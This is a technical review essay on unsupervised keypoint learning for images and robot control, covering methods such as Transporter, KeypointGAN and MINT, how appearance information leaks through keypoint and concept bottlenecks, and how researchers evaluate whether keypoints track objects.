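The decoder in the 2015 spatial autoencoder received only coordinates, so it had to store every colour and texture in its weights. This worked because all the training images for a task showed the same table and objects. With photographs of thousands of different people, keypoint positions don't give the colour of someone's hair, and one set of weights can't store a different face for each photograph. A network that had to rebuild such photographs from keypoints alone would produce blurry images, unless it learned to use the coordinates to encode something besides location.

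Jakab, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Object Landmarks through Conditional Image Generation*, got round this by giving the decoder a second image of the same object. Suppose a video shows a woman turning her head. The training program picks two frames, a source and a target, and the networks have to rebuild the target from the full source frame and only keypoints from the target. The source supplies her hair, her skin and the room behind her. It doesn't show how far her head has turned in the target, so training can lower the error only by making the keypoints record it.

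Such pairs are easy to collect because nobody has to label them. Jakab and colleagues took some from videos of people talking, signing or moving around, and made others by warping each of about 200,000 celebrity photographs in two random ways.

### Redrawing the keypoints

The images are 128 by 128 pixels. A convolutional network, the detector, reduces the target to a set of activation maps of 16 by 16 positions, and a soft-argmax turns each map into a keypoint. The next step is new. The network takes a blank 16 by 16 grid for each keypoint and draws a round blob on it, called a Gaussian, whose value at position $u$ is

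$$g_k(u) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u - f_k \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f_k$ is the keypoint and $\sigma$ sets the blob's width, which is the same for every keypoint in every image. The value is 1 at the keypoint and falls towards 0 with distance.

A second convolutional network turns the source into a separate stack of 16 by 16 feature maps. The blobs join this stack as extra channels, and a generator network enlarges the combined stack in stages into a colour picture. The training program compares the picture with the real target and adjusts all three networks together.

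Jakab and colleagues explain that they reduce each activation map to a point and then draw a new map from that point because the original maps would pass too much information to the generator. Thirty maps of 16 by 16 hold 7,680 numbers, enough for a rough thumbnail of the target, which the generator could learn to enlarge while ignoring the source. Thirty keypoints hold 60 numbers. The blobs drawn from them fill as many grid positions as the original maps, but they add no information, since anyone could recover the coordinates from them exactly.

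Blobs suit the generator better than the 60 numbers, although it could in principle take either. A convolutional network works on patches of a grid, and a blob, unlike a pair of numbers, lies on the same grid as the source's features, at the place it refers to.

In the earlier row of five positions, one object in the middle, two equal objects at the ends and an empty row all gave a keypoint of 3. With $\sigma = 1$, redrawing turns all three into the same blob, (0.14, 0.61, 1, 0.61, 0.14), so the generator receives a sharp peak in the middle even when the filter detected nothing. Finn and colleagues could detect such cases by checking whether an activation map had a sharp peak, but redrawing removes that information by giving every keypoint an equally sharp one.

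### How well the keypoints fit a face

To test the keypoints, Jakab and colleagues froze the trained detector and fitted a linear formula that predicts five labelled points on a face (the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth) from the keypoints. They measured the error as a percentage of the distance between the eyes. They then replaced the keypoints with an ordinary list of numbers from a fully connected layer, retrained the system, and repeated the test on the same celebrity faces.

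| What the generator receives from the target | Error on labelled points (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 unrestricted numbers | 20.60 |
| 20 unrestricted numbers | 21.94 |
| 60 unrestricted numbers | 28.96 |
| 30 keypoints (60 numbers) | 2.58 |

The codes in the last two rows are the same size, so the keypoints' advantage can't come from tighter compression. Jakab and colleagues attribute it to the form of the code, because nothing encourages an unrestricted list of numbers to represent geometry explicitly.

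I would be careful with the size of the gap, though, is what a sceptic might reply, because the test suits keypoints.

A linear formula can recover only positions that are encoded more or less directly, so it might fail on an unrestricted list that contains the nose's position in a nonlinear form. The formula also had no constant term. Keypoints barely move on well-centred faces, so they can stand in for the constant and let the formula predict at least the average face. An unrestricted list may contain no such near-constant values. The experiment is therefore good evidence that keypoints make positions easy to read, but weaker evidence that the other codes lack position information.

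Using pairs of images also matters. A 2018 method by Yuting Zhang and colleagues rebuilds a single image from itself. Its error was 3.16 per cent when training also required the keypoints to follow known warps of the image, and 8.42 per cent without that requirement. Jakab and colleagues, who used pairs, reached 2.58 per cent without giving the networks the warp.

Very few labels are enough to connect the keypoints to named parts of the face. With ten labelled photographs, the linear formula roughly matched the best earlier unsupervised method, and its accuracy hardly improved beyond 500, although 19,000 were available. Researchers still use this kind of test, for example in *Unsupervised Monocular 3D Keypoint Discovery from Multi-View Diffusion Priors* (2025). The test doesn't require any single keypoint to sit on the nose, because the formula can place the nose by combining all 30.

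Some keypoints have an obvious meaning when drawn on the image. Across different faces, one followed the lower chin and another stayed between the eyes. On whole bodies, the keypoints followed the limbs, head and torso, but the model could not distinguish a person's front from their back. On toy cars and aeroplanes, the steadiest keypoints still worked when the lighting or camera height changed, but failed once the toy had turned by more than about 80 degrees.

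Jakab and colleagues also gave the trained generator mismatched pairs. With a house number 3 as the target and a 5 as the source, it produced a 3 in the colours of the 5, although training had only paired digits from the same house number. So the shape comes from the target and most of the style from the source.

What counts as shape depends on the image pairs. The source already supplies anything it shares with the target, so keypoints are useful only for recording differences. Random warps move everything in the picture, while two frames from a fixed camera differ mainly where something has moved. Gopalakrishnan, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Unsupervised Object Keypoint Learning using Local Spatial Predictability*, object that keypoints learned this way depend heavily on the chosen transformation and so lack generality.

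### Moving features between frames

Jakab and colleagues' design doesn't restrict how the generator uses the blobs, so a blob in one place may change the picture some distance away. *Unsupervised Learning of Object Keypoints for Perception and Control* (Kulkarni, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) links a blob's location more closely to the location of the change. The paper describes Transporter, a system built at the AI company DeepMind for agents that play video games.

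Transporter also rebuilds a target frame from a source frame, taken up to 20 steps apart. One network computes feature maps for both frames, $F_s$ and $F_t$, and another finds keypoints in both. The keypoints become Gaussian blobs, which combine into one mask per frame, $H_s$ and $H_t$, with values near 1 around the keypoints and near 0 elsewhere. Transporter then builds a composite, position by position:

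$$\hat{F} = (1 - H_s)(1 - H_t)\,F_s + H_t F_t$$

The method takes the source frame's features, erases them around the keypoints of both frames, and pastes in the target frame's features around the target's keypoints. A final convolutional network turns the combined features into an image, and training minimises the squared difference between that image's pixels and the target's.

For example, suppose a row of five positions has a background with a feature value of 2 and an object with a value of 7. The object moves from position 1 to position 5, so the source is (7, 2, 2, 2, 2) and the target is (2, 2, 2, 2, 7). If the keypoint follows the object, the composite is (0, 2, 2, 2, 7). Only the hole at position 1 is wrong, and the final network can fill it in from its surroundings. If the keypoint stays at position 3, the composite is (7, 2, 2, 2, 2), with the object still at position 1. The final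 network cannot correct this because each pixel it produces depends on only a small patch of the composite. Training therefore pushes keypoints onto things that move.

Kulkarni and colleagues criticise the 2015 spatial autoencoder on the same grounds. Its decoder is a fully connected layer, which computes every pixel from every coordinate, so a keypoint in the top left corner can control pixels in the bottom right. They argue that such a decoder can learn codes that are not spatial. It may use the coordinates as 32 arbitrary numbers. The keypoints that moved with the camera's exposure are an example.

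Kulkarni and colleagues base this criticism on the spatial autoencoder's design, and they did not train one for comparison. The criticism also applies only to the decoder. In the encoder, the soft-argmax still puts each keypoint where its filter responds most, so a keypoint with a sharp response map does lie on something in the image. But the decoder does not ensure that the keypoint describes that thing.

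Transporter gets its closer tie by passing more information from the target. Jakab and colleagues' generator received only positions from the target, but the term $H_t F_t$ copies the target's features from around each keypoint. If an object changes colour between the frames, the copied features include the new colour. This removes one pressure during training to encode appearance in the coordinates. It also means that Transporter is not strictly a location bottleneck, even during training.

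### Checking the keypoints against game memory

Video games make it easier to test whether keypoints follow objects, because the program stores each object's position. Kulkarni and colleagues wrote rules for each of three Atari games to read the true positions from the emulated console's memory. For a task of stacking four blocks, they took the positions from the simulator.

They compared whole paths, from 1 to 200 frames long (200 frames is about 13 seconds of play). For every keypoint and every real object, they computed the average distance between the two paths. They ruled out pairs whose average exceeded the typical size of an object in that game, which was 7.5 to 10 per cent of the image's width. They then matched keypoints to objects one to one. Precision is the share of keypoints that were matched, and recall is the share of objects that were.

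Long paths make the test stricter. A keypoint that switches between two ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man is close to a ghost in every frame, but over 200 frames its path may not match either ghost's path.

Kulkarni and colleagues plotted most of the results as curves. Transporter reached 100 per cent on Pong and outperformed the methods of Jakab and Yuting Zhang on Frostbite and the block task. On Ms. Pac-Man, Jakab and colleagues' method did slightly better than Transporter on shorter paths and about as well at 200 frames.

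The test was lenient in two ways. The researchers set the number of keypoints to the largest number of moving objects in each game, which someone with unlabelled video of an unfamiliar scene would have to guess. They also skipped frames in which an object was absent. A keypoint still has a location after its object leaves the screen, but the test did not count those locations.

### Playing Atari with keypoints and features

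Kulkarni and colleagues then froze Transporter and trained an agent on top of it, with 100,000 steps of play per game. They compared this agent with SimPLe, which learns a model of the game and practises in it. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Game | Agent with Transporter | SimPLe | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 19.3 (4.5) | 12.7 (3.8) | 31.8 |
| Frostbite | 388.3 (142.1) | 254.7 (4.9) | 4,334.7 |
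| Ms. Pac-Man | 999.4 (145.4) | 762.8 (331.5) | 15,693.0 |
| Pong | 10.8 (5.7) | 5.2 (9.7) | 9.3 |
| Seaquest | 236.7 (22.2) | 370.9 (128.2) | 20,182.0 |

The Transporter agent did better on four of the five games, but it had only three training runs per game, and on several games the spread between runs is as large as the gap between agents. The 100,000-step count also excludes the random play used to train Transporter itself. That training set held up to 100,000 pairs of frames, each drawn from a separate stretch of play up to 100 steps long, so collecting them could take millions of steps, though these steps needed no score from the game.

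Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had to rebuild the agent because the original code for the game-playing experiments was not public. Their version scored 455.3 on Seaquest, which would have beaten SimPLe, and 263.7 on Frostbite, which would barely have beaten it. Which games the method does well on seems to depend a good deal on implementation details.

The agent's scores don't show whether locations are enough, because the agent received more than locations. Its input was the coordinates of each keypoint and the image features around it, averaged under the blob. Going by the description of the feature network, that is 128 feature values for every pair of coordinates. The agent could therefore tell a ghost from a cherry by its appearance. Kulkarni and colleagues report no agent that received the coordinates alone, so how much the locations contributed is unknown.

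In another experiment, which relies on the coordinates more directly, they trained an agent without the game's score, rewarding it only for moving a chosen keypoint up, down, left or right. Five keypoints and four directions give 20 skills. The agent also estimated which keypoint its actions could move the most, which was usually the player's character. By picking a random direction for that keypoint every 20 steps, it explored several rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, where random button presses achieve almost nothing.

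Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the gain to having fewer possible sequences to explore. A hundred steps with 18 possible actions allow $18^{100}$ sequences, while five choices among 20 skills allow $20^5$, or 3.2 million. But nearly all of this reduction comes from holding each choice for 20 steps. Holding each button for 20 steps would leave $18^5$ sequences, which is even fewer. The keypoints help because "move the character left" is usually a more useful goal to pursue for 20 steps than pressing one button. A person can also understand that goal without studying the network.

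### Things that do not move

Transporter learns from differences between frames, so its training doesn't reward putting a keypoint on anything that stays still. A reviewer raised this in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Unsupervised Learning of Object Keypoints for Perception and Control* (2019), giving the hypothetical example of a game with fixed obstacles that a player has to steer around but the keypoints would leave out. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that their model can't handle a moving background.

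Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested both weaknesses. Their agents with Transporter keypoints never did better than random play on Battlezone, a tank game in which the whole view shifts as the player turns. The team also added coloured strips at random places in two other games to give a false impression of motion. Transporter placed many of its keypoints on the strips, and the agent's score fell from 455.3 to 357.3 on Seaquest and from 983.0 to 470.0 on Ms. Pac-Man.

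Their own method, PermaKey, looks for places that are hard to predict from their surroundings. A network predicts the features of each small patch from its eight neighbours. Its errors are small inside a uniform area or a familiar object and large at the edge of something distinct. PermaKey then places keypoints where they best account for the errors, using the same kind of Gaussian bottleneck as Jakab and colleagues. With the strips added, its agent scored 562.0 on Seaquest, slightly more than without them, but its score on Ms. Pac-Man dropped from 1,038.5 to 574.7. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the strips hid the fruit. PermaKey is also biased, since it may pick out anything unpredictable, whether or not it matters to the game.

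### Keypoints that can be absent

Other changes handle keypoints that have nothing in the image to mark. One adds a third number to each keypoint, the average strength of its activation map. *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations* (2020) treats this number as roughly the probability that the keypoint exists in the image.

Haque, Kosinski and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Keypoints for Real-Time Fall Detection*, use such a detector in a system that detects falls among older people. If a keypoint's intensity drops to 0.05 or below, the system discards its position and fills the gap from earlier and later frames. They compared the keypoints with those of OpenPose, which was trained on labelled body joints. When part of the body was outside the frame or hidden behind another part, the version using OpenPose missed about half of the falls, while the version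 using unsupervised keypoints detected most of them. Neither was consistently better on people who had not appeared in training. The unsupervised keypoints don't have to correspond to joints, which helps when the joints are out of sight but also means that the points have no names.

An intensity can also reflect more than whether an object is present. If a shadow weakens the filter's response, the intensity falls even though the object is still there, and a later layer could use the intensity to estimate how bright the object is.

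Younes, Schaub-Meyer and Chalvatzaki (2023), in *Entropy-driven Unsupervised Keypoint Representation Learning in Videos*, replaced the intensity with an on/off switch, which can convey at most one bit. Their method, MINT, measures how varied the colours are around each pixel instead of rebuilding images. It rewards keypoints for covering as much of this variety as possible, whether or not anything moves. Another term penalises every keypoint that is on, so training switches off those that add little. Other terms keep each keypoint on the same thing from one frame to the next.

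Younes and colleagues trained MINT and Transporter on 20 videos of simulated objects and tested them on 100 others. MINT put a keypoint on 85.5 per cent of the objects and kept track of 83.8 per cent, compared with 78.7 and 74.5 per cent for Transporter. The largest difference was on their measure of keypoints that land on no object, where Transporter averaged 18.4 and MINT 0.9. Transporter couldn't do well on this measure because it can't switch a keypoint off. MINT has trouble with transparent objects and with objects the same colour as the background, where there is little variety to cover.

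The switch does not solve the problem of two identical objects.

Awan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Landmark Discovery Using Consistency Guided Bottleneck*, changed the width of the blobs instead. They object that a fixed width treats every keypoint as equally meaningful, although some will inevitably be noisy. Their program groups the features found at keypoints across many images and measures how closely each keypoint resembles its nearest group, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It then sets the width to $\sigma_k = 1/e^{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the resemblance. A perfect match gives a width of 0.37 and no resemblance gives a width of 1, so the generator receives a sharper blob for a more reliable keypoint. On a varied set of faces, the error fell from 7.03 per cent with their own version of the fixed-width method to 5.91 per cent. On the celebrity faces, it fell from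 3.99 to 3.50, which is still worse than the 3.19 that Jakab and colleagues had reported with ten keypoints.

*Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026) drops the restriction to locations. Its system learns from video to predict what will happen next, and represents a scene as a set of particles. Each particle has a position, a width and height, a depth that decides which particle hides which, a transparency that can make it invisible, and a list of numbers for its appearance. The decoder draws each particle separately as a small patch and places it at the particle's position, so the position still records where the particle is when the image is rebuilt. Appearance information no longer has to come from a second image or be encoded in the coordinates. But a policy that receives whole particles can respond to an object's colour as easily as to its location, and a person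 who sees only the positions drawn on the image could not tell which the policy was using.

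## Appearance information hidden in keypoint coordinates

A policy that receives only coordinates can still respond to colour if the coordinates encode colour as well as position. Researchers call it leakage when information gets through a bottleneck meant to exclude it. One of the clearest cases involves a stick figure.

*Self-supervised Learning of Interpretable Keypoints from Unlabelled Videos* (Jakab, Gupta et al., 2019) describes KeypointGAN, which learns to find a person's joints from unlabelled videos. Like the same group's 2018 system, it rebuilds one video frame from a second frame of the same person and a description of the pose. Unlike in that system, the encoder draws the pose, producing a grey image of 128 by 128 pixels that is supposed to show only a stick figure. A drawing suits convolutional networks because it lines up with the photograph pixel by pixel.

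Another network, the discriminator, keeps the drawings looking like stick figures. It learns to distinguish the encoder's drawings from ones made from real example poses, while the encoder learns to produce drawings that the discriminator classifies as real.

### Faint patterns in a stick figure

To see how much information a drawing could carry, Jakab and colleagues tested a version whose decoder received only the drawing, without the second frame. Its reconstructions looked reasonably good, even though a stick figure doesn't show details needed to rebuild the photograph, such as the colour of a shirt or the furniture in the background.

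Taking the logarithm of each pixel in the drawing revealed the explanation. The seemingly empty background contained a structured pattern that the decoder had learned to read, and the discriminator had not prevented this. For example, two background pixels with values of 0.0001 and 0.0003, where white is 1, both look black because a screen shows 256 levels of grey and a single level is about 0.004. Their natural logarithms are −9.2 and −8.1, a difference that is easy to see when the picture shows logarithms.

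Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, had found the same behaviour two years earlier. They trained CycleGAN, which translates between two kinds of image without matched examples, on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned a photograph into a map, and a second turned the map back into the photograph. The second network restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof appeared plain grey in the map. Chu and colleagues point out that a single map fits many photographs, which differ in details such as roof colour and tree placement. Because the networks were trained to recover the original photograph, the map had to carry the missing details.

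The hidden signal was fragile. Random noise with a standard deviation of 3/256, too faint to see, damaged the reconstruction about as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG also damaged it. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), on generating microscope images of cell nuclei, exploits this fragility by filtering the finest detail out of CycleGAN's output to suppress the signal. The filter also removes real detail, such as small spots inside the nuclei.

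### From drawing to coordinates and back

KeypointGAN goes further and discards the drawing. A small network turns it into one activation map per joint, and a soft-argmax turns each map into a keypoint. A fixed formula then draws a new stick figure from the keypoints:

$$\beta(p)_u = e^{-\gamma \, d(u,\,p)^2}$$

Here $d(u, p)$ is the distance from pixel $u$ to the nearest limb, where a limb is a straight line between two connected keypoints, and $\gamma$ sets how thin the lines are. The new figure depends only on the coordinates, so a faint background pattern in the encoder's drawing can affect it only by shifting the joints. With 32 joints, the coordinates are 64 numbers, while the encoder's drawing has 16,384 pixels.

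Jakab and colleagues started from CycleGAN and changed one thing at a time. The errors below are distances between predicted and labelled points, given as a percentage of image size for people and of the distance between the eyes for faces.

| System | People | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 3.54 | 11.89 |
| Decoder also receives a second frame | 3.60 | not given |
| Second frame and conversion to coordinates | 2.86 | 9.64 |
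| As above, without CycleGAN's second training cycle (KeypointGAN) | 2.73 | 8.67 |

Supplying the second frame made little difference on its own, presumably because the drawing could still carry the appearance. Adding the conversion to coordinates cut the error on people by about a fifth. When Jakab and colleagues tried the conversion without a second frame, training failed to converge. This is indirect evidence that the conversion blocks appearance information, since the decoder had no other source for it.

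These results measure how well the system finds joints, not how much appearance information remains in the coordinates. A direct test would train a separate network to predict the colour of someone's shirt from the 64 coordinates, but Jakab and colleagues report no such test. The argument that the conversion removes most of the hidden information rests on the small number of coordinates and the improvement in finding joints.

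### Giving the keypoints names

The example poses also give the keypoints names. In the 2018 system, the keypoints had no names until somebody fitted a formula to labelled photographs. KeypointGAN's small network first learns to locate joints in stick figures made from the example poses. Each pose lists the joints in a fixed order, so from the start one channel corresponds to the left elbow and another to the right knee. The poses don't have to come from the people in the videos.

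The method needs few examples, at least for faces. Cutting the number of example faces from 6,000 to 50 raised the error only from 8.67 to 8.92 per cent. For whole bodies, cutting the examples from 400,000 to 50 raised it from 2.73 to 4.05 per cent. The error also depends on where the poses come from. On a harder set of videos, it was 14.46 pixels with poses from other videos in the same collection and 18.94 pixels with poses from a different collection. The 2018 system had an error of 19.12 pixels even with the help of labels.

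The keypoint names are not entirely reliable. KeypointGAN sometimes confuses left and right, and it has trouble with people who are sitting or partly hidden. On faces, a correction fitted to labelled photographs lowered the error from 8.67 to 5.12 per cent. A good part of the error was therefore systematic, with points consistently offset from the features they were named after.

Jakab and colleagues also moved keypoints by hand. Shifting the points around an eye moved the eye in the generated picture, and opening the mouth made the generator fill in teeth. The rest of the face did not change. This is what we would expect if the generator treats the coordinates as positions, though the evidence is a handful of example images.

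### A red block and a green block

Keypoint coordinates can hide much less appearance information than a drawing can, but they can still hide some. I know of no experiment that measures this, so I can only argue for it, and a worked example makes the argument easier to judge.

Suppose a robot's camera sees a block centred at column 60, row 12. The network puts a keypoint at (60, 12) if the block is red and at (61, 12) if it is green. On an image 240 pixels wide, a person would see a dot on the block in both cases. The keypoint would also pass most accuracy tests. The test Kulkarni and colleagues used for Transporter would have allowed an average error of at least 18 pixels here.

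A convolutional network could learn this quite easily. It needs a channel that responds most strongly where there is a red block at the centre of its view or a green block one pixel to the left of the centre. The soft-argmax then converts the location of that response into the keypoint's coordinates.

Reading the colour back out is harder. A later layer that receives only (61, 12) can't tell a green block at column 60 from a red block at column 61. It needs a reference, such as a second keypoint that stays on the block's centre whatever the colour. Subtracting the second keypoint's column from the first's then gives 0 for red and 1 for green, and a layer that computes weighted sums can do this with weights of 1 and −1. If the task is to put red blocks in the left tray and green ones in the right, end-to-end training favours any weight change that helps the network encode colour and read it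 back this way.

The first two claims about interpretability still hold, since the output is a location and that location is on a real object. The third fails because moving the first keypoint one pixel to the right, to test how the arm reacts to a displaced block, also signals to the controller that the block is green.

Chen, Abbeel and Pathak (2021) come closest to observing this in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual 3D Keypoints for Control*. Their system, Keypoint3D, combines views from three cameras into keypoints with three coordinates each, and trains a policy on them while a decoder rebuilds the camera images. They report that the system could hide information about the image in the relative positions of the keypoints, as in the block example, and they call this cheating. They don't say what information was hidden or how much.

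### What limits a hidden code

The capacity depends on the number of keypoints and how finely a later layer can read them. Suppose the layer can distinguish hundredths of a pixel, and nobody would notice an error of up to one pixel in any direction. Each coordinate then has 200 usable values and each keypoint has 40,000, which is about 15 bits. Sixteen keypoints could carry about 245 bits, and the block's colour needs only one. A hundredth of a pixel is a reasonable assumption because computers usually store a number near 60 in steps of about 0.000004.

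Using fewer keypoints reduces the capacity but may leave too little information for the task. When Chen and colleagues used three-sixteenths of the usual number of keypoints, their policy did worse. Rounding each coordinate to a whole pixel would remove codes finer than a pixel, but the coordinates for the red and green blocks would still differ by one pixel. Rounding also has a derivative that, like the argmax's, is useless for training.

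Adding noise to the keypoints is more promising, but a network can weaken its effect by repeating the same signal across keypoints. Suppose a later layer has the position of the block's centre and must distinguish a keypoint at the centre from one a pixel to the right. If random noise with a standard deviation of 2 pixels is added to each keypoint, the best possible classification from one keypoint is right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If all 16 keypoints shift together, the layer can average them and be right about 84 per cent of the time. Chu and colleagues broke CycleGAN's hidden signal with noise, but they added the noise after training. Their result may be a poor guide to training with noise, because the network can then learn to repeat the signal.

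Chen and colleagues add noise during training, but it wouldn't stop a keypoint's position from encoding the block's colour. The noise is proportional to the spread of the activation map, so a keypoint from a broad map moves a lot and one from a sharp map hardly moves. This encourages sharp maps, and they find that it produces them. But a peak one pixel to the right of the block can be just as sharp as one on its centre. The noise was also small, at most about 2 per cent of the spread, and they set it to zero when they trained on randomly shifted images. They report no comparison with and without the noise.

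A decoder that can draw only near each keypoint reduces the reward for hiding appearance information in the coordinates. Shifting a keypoint one pixel to the right makes such a decoder draw the block one pixel too far right, which worsens the reconstruction. But two keypoints on the same block are close enough for the decoder to read them together, so their spacing could still encode the block's colour.

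The policy is usually not restricted in this way. Its fully connected layers can combine any coordinate with any other, and training it together with the keypoints can favor a code that training with the decoder alone would not. Freezing the keypoints before training the policy avoids this. *Representation Matters* (2020), a study of visual inputs for robots, uses only the coordinates of ten Transporter keypoints, without the features that the Atari agent received.

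A simulator could settle the matter for any particular network. Repaint the block, change nothing else, and record whether the keypoints move.

### When true positions reveal too much

Even correct keypoint coordinates can reveal more about a person than people expect. *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition* (2021) measured this in recordings of moving skeletons, which are thought to protect privacy better than video does. Classifiers given only the paths of the joints got a person's gender right 87 per cent of the time on average and identified the person 80 per cent of the time. People differ in their build and in how they move, and accurate joint positions record both, without any network hiding information in the coordinates.

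Face animation has a similar problem. These systems animate a photograph of one person with the movements of another person in a video, using keypoints to describe the movement. *Synergizing Motion and Appearance* (2024) calls appearance leakage a common issue for such methods, because the keypoints also describe the shape of the face in the video, and the animated face drifts towards that shape. In *Motion Manipulation via Unsupervised Keypoint Positioning in Face Animation* (2026), three systems based on flat keypoints scored lower on a measure of whether the result still looks like the person in the photograph. A common way to reduce the leakage is to transfer how far each keypoint moves instead of where it is.

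Whether this counts as leakage depends on what the designer intended the keypoints to represent. The width of a jaw is valid location information, so it is a leak only if the keypoints were supposed to describe movement alone.

### Concept bottleneck models

Leakage is easier to measure when the bottleneck has labels. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-named concepts, such as whether a bird has a red wing or a hooked bill, and then predicts the species from them. People can read the middle layer and, if the model has missed the hooked bill, correct that value and see whether the predicted species changes.

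Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training doesn't enforce this design. It requires each number in the middle layer to predict its concept, but doesn't prevent the number from carrying other information. For "red wing", a value of 2 might mean a probability of 88 per cent and a value of 4 a probability of 98 per cent. Both values indicate a red wing, so the model can use the difference between them to encode the background. The coloured block example works the same way, except that the number there represents a position instead of a probability.

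Their remedy uses information theory. Write $Z_j$ for the number in the middle layer, $C_j$ for its concept and $X$ for the image. Training adds a penalty on

$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$$

which is the information that the number carries about the image beyond what the concept label already gives. It is zero if two images with the same label always produce the same distribution of numbers. In practice the calculation is simple. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the number towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, whatever else the image shows. The encoder also adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The two targets are six standard deviations apart, so the concept survives, while a difference between 2.9 and 3.1 mostly drowns.

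To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images out of the concept list. They trained one classifier to guess these properties from the concept labels alone and another from the labels and the middle layer together. Leakage is the share of the original uncertainty that the middle layer removes.

| Images | Leakage, standard model | Leakage, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, standard model | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
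|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (simple rendered objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The evidence supports the argument against standard concept models well. On the bird photographs, a standard model leaked as much as a network trained without concepts. On Shapes3D, it classified every shape correctly although the concepts contain little information about shape, so nearly all of its success came from information it was not supposed to carry. It also carried 20.6 per cent of the information about the camera's orientation, which was of no use for the task. Since a model can retain information it doesn't need, keypoints may also retain appearance information when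 the task doesn't require it.

The remedy worked completely on the two sets of simple images but only partly on photographs, most obviously on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains hard on varied images. Most of the lost accuracy is to be expected, since a model restricted to inadequate concepts should do badly. Accuracy on the concepts themselves hardly changed, falling from 96.3 to 95.8 per cent on the birds.

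A low leakage score can be misleading if the test covers only some attributes. With the weakest penalty, leakage on Shapes3D fell to 2.5 per cent, yet the model still named every shape. Information about shape was evidently still getting through, but the test measured only the colours of the floor and walls.

Correcting concepts by hand also worked better with the penalty. In standard models, correcting several concepts sometimes made the final answer worse, which Almudévar and colleagues attribute to the correction overwriting leaked information. The penalty made almost no difference to corrections on the animal photographs, where little information had leaked to begin with.

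The same penalty would apply directly to keypoints. For a concept that is a quantity, the method pulls the number towards a multiple of the true value, so for a keypoint it would penalise the squared distance from the object's true position and add noise of a fixed size. Unlike Keypoint3D's noise, this noise would not fade as the maps sharpen. But the method needs the true position in every training image, which unsupervised keypoints are meant to do without. KeypointGAN's example poses are a weaker substitute because they only make the poses plausible as a group, and a knee can move one pixel to encode blue trousers while the pose remains plausible.

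### Keypoints that never move

A keypoint can also fail by carrying nothing. The simplest case is the empty map described earlier, whose keypoint always sits at the centre.

*Unsupervised Keypoints from Pretrained Diffusion Models* (Hedlin, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) finds keypoints with Stable Diffusion, a network that generates images from text. Inside the network, each piece of text has an attention map that shows which parts of the image it relates to. The method adjusts artificial pieces of text until each one's map shrinks to a single small spot, then takes the map's peak as the keypoint. However, a spot in the same place in every image also satisfies this goal perfectly.

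They prevented this by also rotating, shifting and enlarging the images at random and requiring the keypoints to move with them. Without this requirement, the average error on bird photographs rose from 5.4 to 22.2 per cent of the image size. No other part of the method mattered nearly as much. The requirement does not stop a keypoint's position from encoding the colour of the block, because a keypoint one pixel to the right of a green block still moves with the block.

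A keypoint stuck at the same coordinates can't be detected by drawing it on one image, and it may go unnoticed even when drawn on many. If every photograph has a face in the middle, a keypoint stuck in the middle always lands on a nose. With a fixed camera, a stuck keypoint looks the same as one that correctly marks the corner of a table. Moving the camera would distinguish the two, because only the correct keypoint would follow the corner.

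*Object landmark discovery through unsupervised adaptation* (2019) describes a numerical check that uses labelled points to detect stuck keypoints. One formula predicts the labelled points from the keypoints, as in the face test described earlier, and another predicts the keypoints from the labelled points. Stuck keypoints are easy to predict but useless for predicting anything else, so they produce a high error with the first formula and a low error with the second.

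The second direction, predicting keypoints from true positions, can also reveal leakage. The part of a keypoint that the true positions don't predict is either noise or other information about the image. If that part changes with the colour of the block, the keypoint contains information about colour. A keypoint stuck in one place has no unpredicted part, so it would pass any test for leakage. This is why Almudévar and colleagues require each number to predict its concept as well as penalising any other information it contains.

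## Measuring whether keypoints follow objects

Researchers can also use true positions to check whether any keypoint follows the object that a robot has to move, which is a more basic test than the one for leakage. Cramer and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University found that researchers had rarely checked this. They argue that a keypoint serves as a sensor reading, so it should be judged by how accurately and reliably it tracks an object over time.

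As the lego experiment suggested, an autoencoder's training loss is a poor measure of whether its keypoints follow objects. Suppose the decoder rebuilds a grey picture of 60 by 60 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and a cube covers 20 pixels and is 0.5 darker than the table. If the decoder draws the cube somewhere that doesn't overlap its true position, 40 pixels are off by 0.5 and the squared errors add up to 10. Making every pixel 0.053 too bright gives about the same total.

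Drawing the keypoints on a few images is more informative, but it misses what happens in the frames between them. When a robot pushes a cube, a keypoint at the spot where the gripper touches the cube could be following either one, and only frames in which they separate would show which. Papers still commonly use such pictures as evidence. *Prescribed Performance Control of Deformable Object Manipulation in Spatial Latent Space* (2025), on robots that handle soft materials, compares several keypoint methods using an L-shaped sponge as its example.

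Researchers can also train a robot on the keypoints and see whether it succeeds. In the experiments at Aachen, this took about ten times as much computing as training the autoencoder. When a robot fails, it is also unclear whether the keypoints or the robot's learning caused the failure.

### From two paths to one score

A keypoint that stays on the corner of a cube is as useful to a controller as one on the centre, because the corner and the centre move together. But if the simulator gives the centre as the true position, the distance between them would count as an error in every frame. Cramer and colleagues therefore correct the keypoint's path before they measure anything:

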